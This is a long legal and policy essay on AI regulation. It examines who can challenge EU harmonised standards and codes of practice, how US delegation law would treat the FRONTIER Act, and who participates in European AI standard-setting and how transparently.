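Suppose that in 2028 an employer's hiring system rejects a qualified applicant because it scores people from her ethnic group too low. The system's provider followed a harmonised standard on bias that the Commission had cited in 2027 (no such standard exists yet). The system stayed within the gap between groups' scores that the standard permits.

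Her easiest claim is against the employer, in a national court, under discrimination law. The standard should not defeat that claim because, as in *James Elliott*, the presumption concerns compliance with one EU law and does not determine what the parties owe each other under other laws. The judge might still treat the provider's compliance as evidence that the provider was careful.

If an AI system had physically injured her, she could also use the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts applying it presume that a product is defective if it does not meet mandatory safety requirements. She could find it much harder to rely on that presumption if the provider had followed a cited standard.

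She may also want the permitted gap removed from the standard so that it does not harm anyone else. She could complain to the national authority that enforces the AI Act, but the authority would have to overcome the presumption of conformity. Only a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection to the standard. Legislators could change this rule. The Commission's October 2026 proposal would replace the regulation that contains the objection procedure, as Adach (2026) explains in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

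A direct challenge would go to the General Court and would most naturally target the Commission's decision to cite the standard. The EU treaties allow about two months from publication to bring a challenge, so by 2028 she would be too late. Even if she had applied in time, she would have had to show that the decision concerned her directly. The Commission could reply that its decision gave providers a legal benefit, and that she was harmed only because a provider adopted the standard and an employer then used the system.

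For many other EU acts, she would also have to show "individual concern". Since the 1963 *Plaumann* ruling, this has meant being affected in a way that sets her apart from everyone else. She might not have to show this for the citation decision if it needed no further implementing measures.

A campaign group might also fail to get its challenge heard. Chambers' *EU General Court bars patient association from challenging medicine authorisation refusal* describes a recent case in which a patient association contested the European Commission's refusal to renew a drug's authorisation. The court dismissed the case because the association lacked standing, the right to bring it.

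Her remaining route is a preliminary reference, in which a national court hearing her case could ask the Court of Justice whether the citation decision was valid, since national judges cannot annul EU acts. The two-month deadline would not stop her, because she had no realistic chance to sue earlier. But the question must matter to the case, and the *James Elliott* rule makes that harder to show. If she can win her discrimination claim whatever the standard permits, the judge has no need to ask about it. She would do better to sue the national authority for refusing to act against the provider, because that dispute would depend on whether the system complied with the AI Act.

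Lower courts can choose whether to refer a question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, while courts of last resort normally must. If a court of last resort wrongly refused, a litigant could sue the state for damages. The Court of Justice's *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026) summarises two September rulings on such claims. The claimant must show that the court broke a rule meant to give individuals rights, and that the breach was sufficiently serious. A Romanian farmer failed because he relied on rules about identifying farmland precisely, which protect the EU's finances. Former employees of a Portuguese airline had a stronger case, because the rules in their dispute protect workers.

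The applicant could argue that the AI Act's requirements protect people like her, although the Court has not yet decided whether they give her rights she can enforce. Her claim could also take decades. In the airline case, the airline dismissed its employees in 1993, Portugal's Supreme Court rejected their claim in 2009, and the Court of Justice ruled on the state's liability in 2026.

### Challenging the code of practice or the guidelines

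The code of practice is harder to challenge in court than a cited harmonised standard because it has less legal force. The most obvious act to challenge is the Commission's finding that the code is adequate. But the General Court can annul only acts with binding legal effects, and the 2026 amendments removed the procedure that could have given the code general validity.

Challenges to the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models face the same obstacle, though a 2021 ruling offers a way around it. A French banking federation objected to European Banking Authority guidelines that the French regulator had adopted. The Court of Justice held that nobody could challenge the guidelines directly, because they were not binding, but that it could rule on their validity when a national court asked. It then upheld them. The same reasoning would probably apply to the AI guidelines, and perhaps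 to the Commission's assessment of the code.

Preliminary references may be rare, however, because they must come from a case in a national court, and the Commission, rather than national authorities, supervises general-purpose models. Most disputes about these models will therefore begin when the Commission takes a decision against a provider.

This favours companies. If the Commission fined Meta for lacking a safeguard that appears only in the code, Meta could ask the General Court to annul the decision and argue that Article 55 of the AI Act does not require that safeguard. Under the Act, EU judges may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The guidelines could also help a provider, since EU courts expect the Commission to follow its own published guidance or explain why it has not.

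Someone who thinks the AI Office has accepted too much risk has no comparable decision to challenge, and may never learn what the Office accepted. They could complain to the Office or to the European Ombudsman, who can criticise the Commission but cannot overrule it. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about AI standards.

### What Congress can delegate

American courts hold that Congress may not give away its power to legislate. Since *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), they have asked whether a statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the body that receives the power. The Supreme Court has found that principle missing only twice, both times in 1935 and both times in the National Industrial Recovery Act. Part of that act let the President approve "codes of fair competition" drafted by trade groups, and it gave almost no guidance on what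 the codes should achieve.

Later judgments have been very permissive. The Court has upheld powers to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest" and to set "fair and equitable" prices. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it upheld a duty to set air quality limits "requisite to protect the public health". It also said that an agency cannot make an unconstitutional statute valid by reading it narrowly, and that Congress must give more guidance when it grants broader power.

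The Court has also considered how much risk is acceptable. In a 1980 case, it set aside a strict federal limit on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. Four of the five justices in the majority objected that the agency that set it had not first found that workers faced a "significant" risk. Three of those four thought a one-in-a-billion chance of death was plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might want to reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance. They largely left the agency to judge risks between those two figures.

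*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is the most recent major test. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect money from telecoms companies to subsidise phone and internet services for groups such as poor and rural households. Challengers objected that the law did not cap the amount. The Court upheld the law six to three, reasoning that it allowed the FCC to raise only what was "sufficient" for purposes Congress had described.

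### When private bodies may take part

The law on delegating power to private bodies developed from two cases about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the largest producers and a majority of miners agree on wages and hours that would bind every other producer. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because the people given the power could have interests opposed to those of the people they controlled.

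Congress tried again with a law that let local boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority. Private bodies can therefore advise an agency and draft rules for it, but the agency must keep the power to decide.

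*Consumers' Research* shows how little control an agency needs to keep over a private company's work. Each quarter, a private company estimated how much money the subsidies would need, and the FCC used those estimates to set telecom companies' payments. Under FCC rules, the estimates counted as approved if the FCC did nothing for 14 days. The majority still found that the FCC was in charge. It also rejected an appeals court's theory that two lawful delegations, one to an agency and one from the agency to a private company, could together be unlawful.

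### How courts read an agency's powers

Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The dispute began when federal officials required owners of herring boats to pay for the observers who monitored their catch, although the statute did not clearly allow this. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider the agency's view, especially where it rests on expertise, but they do not have to accept it.

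Agencies still have discretion if Congress grants it. A statute can do this by telling an agency to define a term or fill in details, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". The court then decides how far that discretion extends and whether the agency used it reasonably.

Courts fill more of the gaps in an open-ended AI safety rule when the statute does not clearly authorize a regulator to fill them. Suppose a statute prohibits "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and gives an agency only the power to collect penalties. Judges would decide what "unreasonable" means, and the agency's view would be one of several they considered. If the statute instead told the agency to define unreasonable risk by regulation, the agency could set a numerical threshold, and judges would mainly check its reasoning.

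### Applying the tests to the FRONTIER Act

As introduced in the U.S. House, the FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary write "minimum requirements" for companies' safety frameworks. The strongest constitutional argument against this power is that the bill lists nine topics for the requirements but doesn't say how strict they should be or what they should achieve. The bill's test of acceptable risk, which weighs a model's benefits against its dangers, appears in the provisions on verifiers, not in the instruction to write framework rules.

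Supporters have the better argument under current law, and the power would probably survive a court challenge. The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths and property damage, and defines a framework as a set of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate that risk. These definitions give far more direction than "public interest", a standard the Court has accepted for decades.

*Loper Bright* is a more serious problem for an ambitious regulator. Judges would probably accept a rule that made companies state their risk thresholds in measurable terms, because Congress would have expressly asked for such requirements, but they could well reject a rule that capped the risk itself. A developer would argue that the power to set minimum requirements for a document does not include the power to limit what the company may build. It could also cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the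 Court required clear congressional authority for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. If legislators want the Under Secretary to have the power to cap risk, they should put that in the bill.

Licensed private verifiers raise the *Carter Coal* question. Supporters can point to the Under Secretary's control over verifiers' plans and licences. Verifiers would recommend corrections but could not fine a developer or stop a release. Only the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order, and government lawyers would have to ask a court for penalties. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, whereas the coal producers in *Carter Coal* were setting terms for their own competitors. Fathom adds that the bill holds companies and verifiers to one public test, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk.

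The opposing argument is that a private verifier, rather than the agency, would apply that test to each model. In *Adkins* and *Consumers' Research*, the agency could review the private body's actual proposal before it affected anyone. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would approve a verifier's methods in advance, and the verifier would then decide whether a particular model's benefits outweighed its chance of causing a catastrophe. The developer would have to publish redacted findings, and the bill gives it no way to appeal them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, praises it for letting Commerce set the licensing criteria and intervene only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. A challenger could use the same description to argue that the private body is in charge.

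A federal appeals court accepted a related argument in 2024, holding that a private horseracing authority could not enforce safety rules when the responsible agency reviewed the authority's decisions only afterwards. The Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider in light of its decision in *Consumers' Research*.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably survive a court challenge, because a verifier's opinion would not itself forbid anything. The November revision adds corrective orders, so it would matter more whether the regulator or the verifier makes the decision. The regulator would keep that power if it examined the evidence before issuing an order. If it routinely copied verifiers' recommendations into binding orders, challengers would have a much better case.

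The SAFE AI Act's proposed limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" could face closer scrutiny than either version, because under *Whitman* the power to control the pace of a whole industry's research needs more guidance than the power to control what safety documents contain.

These federal limits do not apply to state legislatures, but states have their own. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health council's rules on indoor smoking, partly because the council had weighed public health against business interests without direction from the legislature. New York's new AI office could face the same objection if it used its general rule-making power to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

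### Who can sue over an American rule

A developer could challenge a FRONTIER regulation in federal court as soon as the rule imposed real costs on it. It would normally have six years to sue, and under *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024) that period starts when the rule first injures the company suing. A laboratory founded in 2032 could therefore contest a rule from 2027. In the EU, the deadline for a direct challenge would have passed long before, leaving only a preliminary reference.

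Guidance from CAISI would be harder to challenge, because courts generally review only final agency actions with legal consequences. A company might have to wait until an agency relied on the guidance in a decision against it.

Under the bill's rules for emergency orders, a developer would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional objections. If the provisional order lapsed after 45 days, the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts, but a court might never examine whether those facts had justified the first one. Challenges to a final order would go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set the order aside if it was unlawful, "arbitrary" or "capricious".

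The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt, which would give companies a legal way to resist informal White House pressure over releases.

A member of the public who thought a rule too weak would find it harder to challenge in court than a developer who thought it too strict. She would have to show that the rule had caused her a concrete injury, or was about to, and that a court order would help. General concern about catastrophe would not normally be enough. She could petition for a stricter rule and sue if the agency refused, but courts rarely overturn such refusals. They almost never order an agency to take enforcement action, so she would have little chance of forcing the Secretary to stop a dangerous model.

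The bill's liability shield would also defeat a claim by someone injured in a disaster, even one of wilful misconduct, if the verifier had followed its legal duties and the Under Secretary's guidance. The injured person therefore could not use a lawsuit against the verifier to show that the guidance itself was too lax.

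## Who takes part in European standard-setting and what the public can see

A person harmed by a weak harmonised standard will rarely get a court to review it, so the best time to influence the text is while JTC 21 is still writing it. The committee's work on bias shows why it matters who is present. In December 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce for the committee, described the planned standard as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A rejected job applicant might care more about a bias that neither company specified. Someone has to raise that point in a committee meeting, and the public cannot read the minutes.

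### Two counts of the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, tried to reconstruct one for *Bias baked in*. It searched LinkedIn for people who said they were involved in the committee. It added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and a few more from conference biographies and similar pages. It found 143 people, of whom 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies.

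The other count comes from the committee itself, whose task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire on 14 March 2025. It asked respondents about their nationality, gender, experience, the interests they represented and the time they could give. The results are on an internal platform. The European Commission summarised them in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, but gave no breakdown or number of respondents.

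| | January 2025 sample | March 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Method | LinkedIn and other online sources | Questionnaire to participants |
| Academia | 16% (including think tanks) | No separate figure |
| Civil society | 9% | No separate figure |
| Corporations and consultancies | 55% | No separate figure |
| Civil society, academics, public authorities and independents together | At most 45% | More than half |

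The last row explains much of the apparent conflict. The survey includes public authorities and independents, but the 16 and 9 per cent figures do not. The January sample had another 29 people who were not in business or in either of the groups those figures count. Adding them gives 65 of 143, or 45 per cent, which may be only slightly below the survey's figure.

Consultants could account for the rest of the difference. The January count groups them with industry because companies can hire them without anyone having to declare it. But a self-employed consultant might reasonably tick "independent" on a questionnaire. If all 24 consultants in the January sample had done so, the last row would show 62 per cent for the same 143 people. Whether industry has a majority therefore depends partly on who pays the consultants, which they do not have to disclose publicly.

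Both methods probably also skewed the results. A LinkedIn search is more likely to find people who advertise their committee work, as consultants have reason to do. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a bias, but one seems likely. The questionnaire went to participants directly, but people who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to answer it.

The Commission has not been a reliable source on the committee's membership either. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority and said it could see the list of more than 200 registered experts. Thirteen months later, it told the Ombudsman that the list does not include experts' professional affiliations, so the list alone could not have shown an industry majority. The committee now has more than 1,000 experts, so neither count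 is likely to describe it well.

### Who has influence in the committee

Headcounts also don't show how people from the same company act together in meetings. A company with offices in several countries can join the national standards body in each. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting, and one described experts from seven countries raising their hands to support similar views. This looked like consensus until it emerged that they all had the same line manager. The January count found four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM, while most of the European companies it identified had one representative.

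The national bodies hold the votes, and each forms its position in a national committee. Industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society accounted for 4 per cent of the French committee and two of the British committee's 89 members. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position agreed at home, but one expert explained that delegates can still exert influence by supporting a proposal half-heartedly or asking a well-timed question.

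These interviews need some caution because many of the interviewees were anonymous and the organisation that chose them campaigns against corporate influence. But Sebastian Hallensleben, then the committee's chair, agreed on the record that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profits, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can".

The Commission argues in its defence that standards need technical expertise and that companies are their main users. This is convincing when a standard sets a method for measuring a system's accuracy, but much weaker when it sets how much bias people must tolerate, because those who bear the consequences are not the standard's users.

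### Barriers to taking part

Members usually pay their own travel costs, and both companies and charities may have to pay a fee to join a national body. Following the work also takes a lot of time. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC, said that collecting her members' feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. An officer of one national committee estimated that about twenty people kept track of the work and that at most five wrote the text.

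EU law recognises four organisations that speak for groups with less money. They are ETUC for workers, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for environmental interests and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms. All four can join JTC 21's discussions but cannot vote.

At a CEN and CENELEC (2026) event for committee officers in January, ETUC complained in its slides that only "professional" standardisers could afford to participate. ETUC can try to influence votes through the national bodies, but it does not have an expert for each of the 34 countries. It also has the right to issue a formal opinion on a draft, but rarely does so. It described this right as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth".

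The national route is not easy for smaller groups. *Annexes survey results* (2024), from Workstream 3 of the EU's High-Level Forum on standardisation, reports that eight of the 14 member states that answered had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups and academics take part.

### Grants and committee posts

The EU pays the four organisations directly. On average, SBS receives €1.65 million a year, ANEC €1.37 million, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. These sums cover all their work on standards, including toys and machinery as well as AI. Other EU schemes pay individual experts or help recruit them from universities, small firms and societal organisations.

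A Commission evaluation in June 2025 found that EU funding mostly offset the four organisations' costs, but that the length and cost of the process and a lack of skills still made participation difficult. Both findings can be true because a grant can cover an organisation's costs for the meetings it attends even if it has to miss others.

Some of the organisations also hold posts in JTC 21. SBS leads the working group that drafts the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. ETUC has chaired the inclusiveness task group since the group began in January 2023, and an ANEC representative recently became co-chair. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly monitors the AI work. Other non-profits are also active, including the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

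SBS's post is probably the most valuable, because the leader of a working group can help decide when its members have reached consensus. The group SBS leads agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286 in October 2025, according to the November issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). But small AI companies share larger ones' interest in cheap compliance, so SBS's post does not necessarily give more influence to the people AI systems are used to judge.

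A non-profit can also join a national delegation, as SaferAI did for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen. It can then influence a vote, but it must first persuade the other members of its national committee.

The consumer groups ANEC and BEUC have asked for influence as well as seats and money. Their *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposed a system in which societal groups "are not only present but can have an impact". In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises EU institutions, called for adequate funding, simpler access and clearer governance of technical committees.

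### What stays confidential

Outsiders cannot see JTC 21's minutes, membership list or working drafts. CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations bar members from sharing working documents outside the bodies cooperating on the work. Even on the internal platform, an expert's entry shows the national body that appointed them but not their employer.

The code of conduct also bars members from disclosing another participant's identity or affiliation when they use information from outside the official minutes, unless that person consents. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the rule without this limit, which makes it look like a complete ban. Some members appear to treat it as one. A non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that the rules were very broad, adding, "I cannot even discuss who is on the committee".

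Copyright is one reason for the secrecy. Experts assign CEN and CENELEC the rights to exploit their contributions, and the two bodies' national members sell the finished standards. The Commission argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm the two bodies' commercial interests. It also cited data protection as a reason for withholding the minutes and the names. The code presents its own rule as a matter of respect for others and for the professional culture of standard-setting. Such a rule can also encourage open discussion, because an engineer may be more willing to criticise an employer's preferred approach if nobody will repeat the remark outside.

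Critics reply that these documents shape what becomes EU law, so the public should know who wrote them and on whose behalf. They want CEN and CENELEC to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and they want consultants to name their clients.

The case for publishing affiliations is strong. Copyright in a draft does not cover the fact that its editor works for Microsoft. Data protection may limit what CEN and CENELEC can publish about individuals, but it does not prevent them from publishing how many participants work for each type of employer. A few national bodies already publish who sits on their AI committees. Protecting free discussion is a better reason for confidentiality, but it mainly applies to who said what. Minutes could record decisions and reasons without naming speakers.

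The public can see some of the work. JTC 21 has a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and in autumn 2024 its chair published an overview of several dozen projects, a step he called highly unusual for a standards committee. Anyone in a member country can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and the courts have widened access to finished harmonised standards. An outsider can therefore compare the enquiry draft with the final text, but cannot find out why the committee changed some parts and not others.

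### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that drafted EN 18286. On 16 July, while that request was still open, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the Commission had a duty to make the process open and balanced, and should apply rules like those for its own expert groups. In August, the Commission answered the request, saying that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations.

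The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions. Five were about how it monitored the drafting and would review the results, three were about confidentiality and openness, and five were about who took part. She also asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations.

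The European Commission said in January 2025 that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies wrote or how they worked. This particularly concerned Anjinho, who found it hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*, in which the Court of Justice described the Commission's role as "detailed monitoring".

The Commission largely conceded this point in its reply of 12 February 2026. It said that the Ombudsman had quoted only part of its statement, and accepted that it has a "central role" before, during and after the drafting. But it defended the secrecy, arguing that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard, so the Court's ruling on access to harmonised standards does not cover drafts or minutes.

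The Commission also rejected applying the rules for expert groups to the committee. It objected that these rules, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a fair objection to copying the rules in full, but not to requiring disclosure alone, because a company's employee can declare an interest and remain on the committee.

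On 30 April 2026, Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified the Commission's role and its efforts to include more groups, but that transparency remained a problem. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the Court had not decided whether there could be an overriding public interest in releasing minutes, agendas and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness and how it would handle requests for such documents.

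Her decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, subjected standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the bodies' procedures more open, and made "a series of suggestions" for doing so, which the summary does not list.

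The decision has limited force because the Ombudsman oversees the Commission, not CEN and CENELEC, and she asked the Commission to encourage the two bodies to be more open rather than compel them. EU institutions usually cooperate with her office, and Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026) reports that they followed 78 per cent of its suggestions. But the Commission could follow this one by writing a letter to CEN and CENELEC, even if their minutes stayed closed.

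The Commission could go further by asking CEN and CENELEC to include membership figures by type of employer in their six-monthly progress reports, and publishing them. That would be too late for EN 18286, which gained its presumption of conformity six weeks before the decision, but most of the other AI standards are still in development.

### Which comments change a draft

The clearest known case of an outside comment changing a JTC 21 draft is one from the Commission. In autumn 2025, the working group on cybersecurity showed the Commission its draft before the public enquiry. Commission officials identified improvements the draft needed to qualify as a harmonised standard. The drafting team then began what ETUC called a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". The team had a strong reason to respond, because the Commission decides whether to cite the finished standard.

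Commission representatives also told the Copenhagen meeting that they would assess every requested standard before its public enquiry. This should catch legal faults earlier, but it also means the public will usually see a draft only after the drafters have tried to satisfy the Commission. By then, the drafters may be reluctant to reopen major choices.

Participation inside the committee can also matter. An expert who sits on both JTC 21 and its international counterpart told Corporate Europe Observatory that international AI standards define risk in a way that, in a European standard, would have let companies weigh risks to people's rights against "opportunity and profit". The expert said nobody challenged the definition internationally until JTC 21 examined it in the context of regulation. The AI Act's purpose may have mattered more here than the presence of any particular group.

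Civil society members said in the same investigation that their work in the working groups was improving the protection of fundamental rights. This is plausible because those groups write the text and work by consensus, so a persistent expert can influence it without a vote. But no published example connects a change to one of their comments. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, said their impact would become clear only after voting. Since then, CEN and CENELEC have allowed some AI standards to skip the second ballot.

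The evidence about the public enquiry is weaker still. The scope of EN 18286 changed after its enquiry opened, but there is no public record of who asked for the change. While drafting the risk management standard, the working group had to deal with more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions, which shows that members were active but not whether their requests succeeded. JTC 21 settles comments in confidence, whereas a US agency would have to explain publicly why it had rejected a serious objection.

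Consultation had little visible effect on the fast-track measures of October 2025. CEN-CENELEC said it had consulted the four recognised organisations before adopting the measures. Some of the committee's experts then raised concerns, and ETUC reports that the chair took these into account in a plan for carrying out the measures. The measures stayed in place, including the small drafting group of already active experts, which favoured people who had the time to take part from the start.

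## Which body should answer which question

Standards bodies, regulators, code drafters and companies have all filled gaps in AI laws. The table compares one text from each: the quality management standard EN 18286, the Commission's guidelines on who counts as the provider of a general-purpose model, the EU code of practice, and the framework Anthropic published to meet California's SB 53.

| | Standards bodies (EN 18286) | Regulator (Commission guidelines) | Code drafters (EU code) | Company (Anthropic) |
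|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from mandate to first usable text | 41 months (May 2023 to October 2026) | 12 months (July 2024 to July 2025) | 10 months (September 2024 to July 2025) | 3 months (September to December 2025) |
| Who decides | National standards bodies, then the Commission when it cites the text | The Commission | Independent chairs, then the Commission when it assesses the text | The company |
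| What the public can see | The enquiry draft and the final text, but no minutes or list of members | The final text | Three drafts and the final text | The framework and a justification for each material change |
| Who can object | Anyone can comment on the enquiry draft, but only a member state or the European Parliament can object formally | Mainly a company that the Commission has acted against | Participants could comment on drafts, and providers can refuse to sign | Nobody, if a threshold is merely lax |
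| How it changes | The committee revises it and the Commission cites the new version | The Commission issues a new version | The AI Office can start a review, and the Commission interprets the current text in reports | The company rewrites it and publishes material changes within 30 days |

The times are only roughly comparable. The count for EN 18286 starts with the Commission's request, which *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) dates to 22 May 2023, before legislators had finished the Act. If both counts start at the Act's publication in July 2024, the standard took 27 months and the code 12, so the standards bodies were about half as fast as the code drafters rather than a quarter as fast. The end date is debatable too. Companies could obtain the standard by 30 July 2026, when the standards bodies announced its publication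 in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), but it gave them no legal benefit until 14 October.

The texts also differ in coverage and legal force. EN 18286 covers one of the ten areas in the Commission's request. The code covers all the duties in Article 55 but carries no presumption of conformity. The Commission's guidelines mostly settle who is covered, and they do not bind courts. A regulator would probably take longer to write a binding rule, since New York's procedure alone normally requires at least 60 days for comments, whereas Anthropic already had a detailed voluntary policy to work from.

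The processes generally took longer when more parties had to agree. Anthropic needed only its own approval, while EN 18286 needed consensus among experts, support from national bodies and a decision by the Commission. Starting early also reduced participation. Berendt and colleagues point out that the Act was not yet in force in May 2023, so the Commission did not have to consult the member states' AI Board or the Act's advisory forum, which must balance commercial and non-commercial interests.

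### Keeping value choices in public hands

Many critics of the European system would accept slower or less expert decisions if publicly answerable bodies made the choices about values. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, apply this principle to fundamental rights. They argue that a technical standard can define ways of measuring fairness and ensure that everyone measures it the same way. But they think regulators and judges, rather than the standard, should decide which definition of fairness applies to a particular use, how much unfairness is tolerable, and how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

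Their main reason is that technical definitions of fairness can conflict. COMPAS, a program used in the United States to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes, treated Black defendants unfairly by one measure and fairly by another. If two groups reoffend at different recorded rates, an imperfect score generally cannot have the same error rates for both groups and also indicate the same likelihood of reoffending for both. A committee that wrote one formula into a standard would therefore be choosing between two ideas of equal treatment.

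Facial recognition raises a similar problem. A false match can lead police to accuse the wrong person, while a false non-match can lock someone out of a building or a service. A developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The method of summarising errors also matters, because an average across ethnic groups can hide very poor results for one of them. Comparing the groups with the best and worst results would reveal this, but small changes in the test can greatly alter that comparison.

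Gornet and Maxwell also argue that fairness thresholds are legally unacceptable because they would permit a certain level of discrimination. This objection applies poorly to catastrophic risk, since safety law often tolerates some risk of death, and legislators could set a limit for AI models without authorising anyone to violate a right. Their argument about who is entitled to choose still applies, because the people exposed to a catastrophe have no more say in a standards committee than rejected job applicants do.

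The main weakness of Gornet and Maxwell's proposal is that judges usually rule after the harm has happened, so a regulator would have to set any limit on catastrophic risk beforehand. A standard that lists many measures without choosing among them also lets a company publish whichever makes it look best, a risk they acknowledge.

Galvagna (2023) interviewed seven people in spring 2022 for *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Most of them were involved in JTC 21. Ansgar Koene, who led one of its working groups, said that experts "dance around" phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they have no right to set society's norms. The experts preferred to write procedures that public authorities could use to check systems against their own thresholds.

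James Davenport, a professor at the University of Bath who represented the British standards body, gave the example of software that shortlists job applicants. The law did not specify whether a shortlist should contain equal numbers of men and women, match the mix of applicants, or follow some other pattern. If neither lawmakers nor the committee decides, the company's programmers have to.

Galvagna suggests two public bodies that could make such choices instead. The Commission could write common specifications after consulting rights experts, civil society groups and organisations that involve the public in policymaking. Alternatively, a new benchmarking institute could decide how to measure risks to rights and which levels are acceptable. She also proposes EU funding for a wider range of interest groups, and a hub that would train civil society organisations and represent them in meetings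 they could not attend.

Neither body would be as democratic as the proposal implies. Galvagna notes that the national representatives who vote on measures such as common specifications are usually officials from trade and economy ministries. A benchmarking institute would also be unelected. If it were a separate EU agency, the case law on delegation would probably require legislators to set fairly tight limits on its discretion. Legislators would then have to settle some of the value questions themselves, which may be the best argument for the idea.

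### Expert boards and government institutes

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) worry more about standards becoming outdated. Their paper, *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, proposes a permanent board that would keep revising the methods auditors use to examine AI developers. They point out that between 2022 and the end of 2023, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to handle images, while outside programmers used the same kind of model to build agents that carried out multi-step plans. An audit designed for the original chatbot would have missed much of this.

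A fixed limit can also become a target, since a company that finds compliance expensive has a reason to get as close to it as possible. Manheim and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine both the finished model and how the company collects data, trains models and treats staff who report problems.

The proposed board would partly follow FASB, the US accounting board, which gives guidance whenever a new kind of transaction appears. It would improve the evidence available to lawmakers, who would decide what to require. An auditor can report that a company is insolvent without deciding whether it should be allowed to continue trading. Similarly, an AI auditor could establish whether a developer trained a model on copyrighted books and leave regulators to decide whether that should be legal.

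Manheim and colleagues depart from this division elsewhere in the paper, where they want standard-setting groups to define tests that models must pass when new dangers emerge. Such a test is a requirement, and whoever writes it decides which models reach the public.

They also concede that a board would not by itself prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to supervise it. They want developers to participate actively, along with auditors, regulators and people harmed by AI. FASB's long retreat on stock options is a warning, and an AI board would face a much more concentrated industry. Continual revision could increase the risk of capture, because the companies can afford to send staff to every meeting.

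Government AI safety institutes might be harder for industry to capture, since they employ their own technical experts. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates three ways they could help write standards for frontier models. Its criteria are responsiveness (keeping up with the technology), legitimacy (broad involvement and acceptance by the countries concerned) and expertise (the technical knowledge to write usable standards).

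| Who would write the standards | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes from the ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
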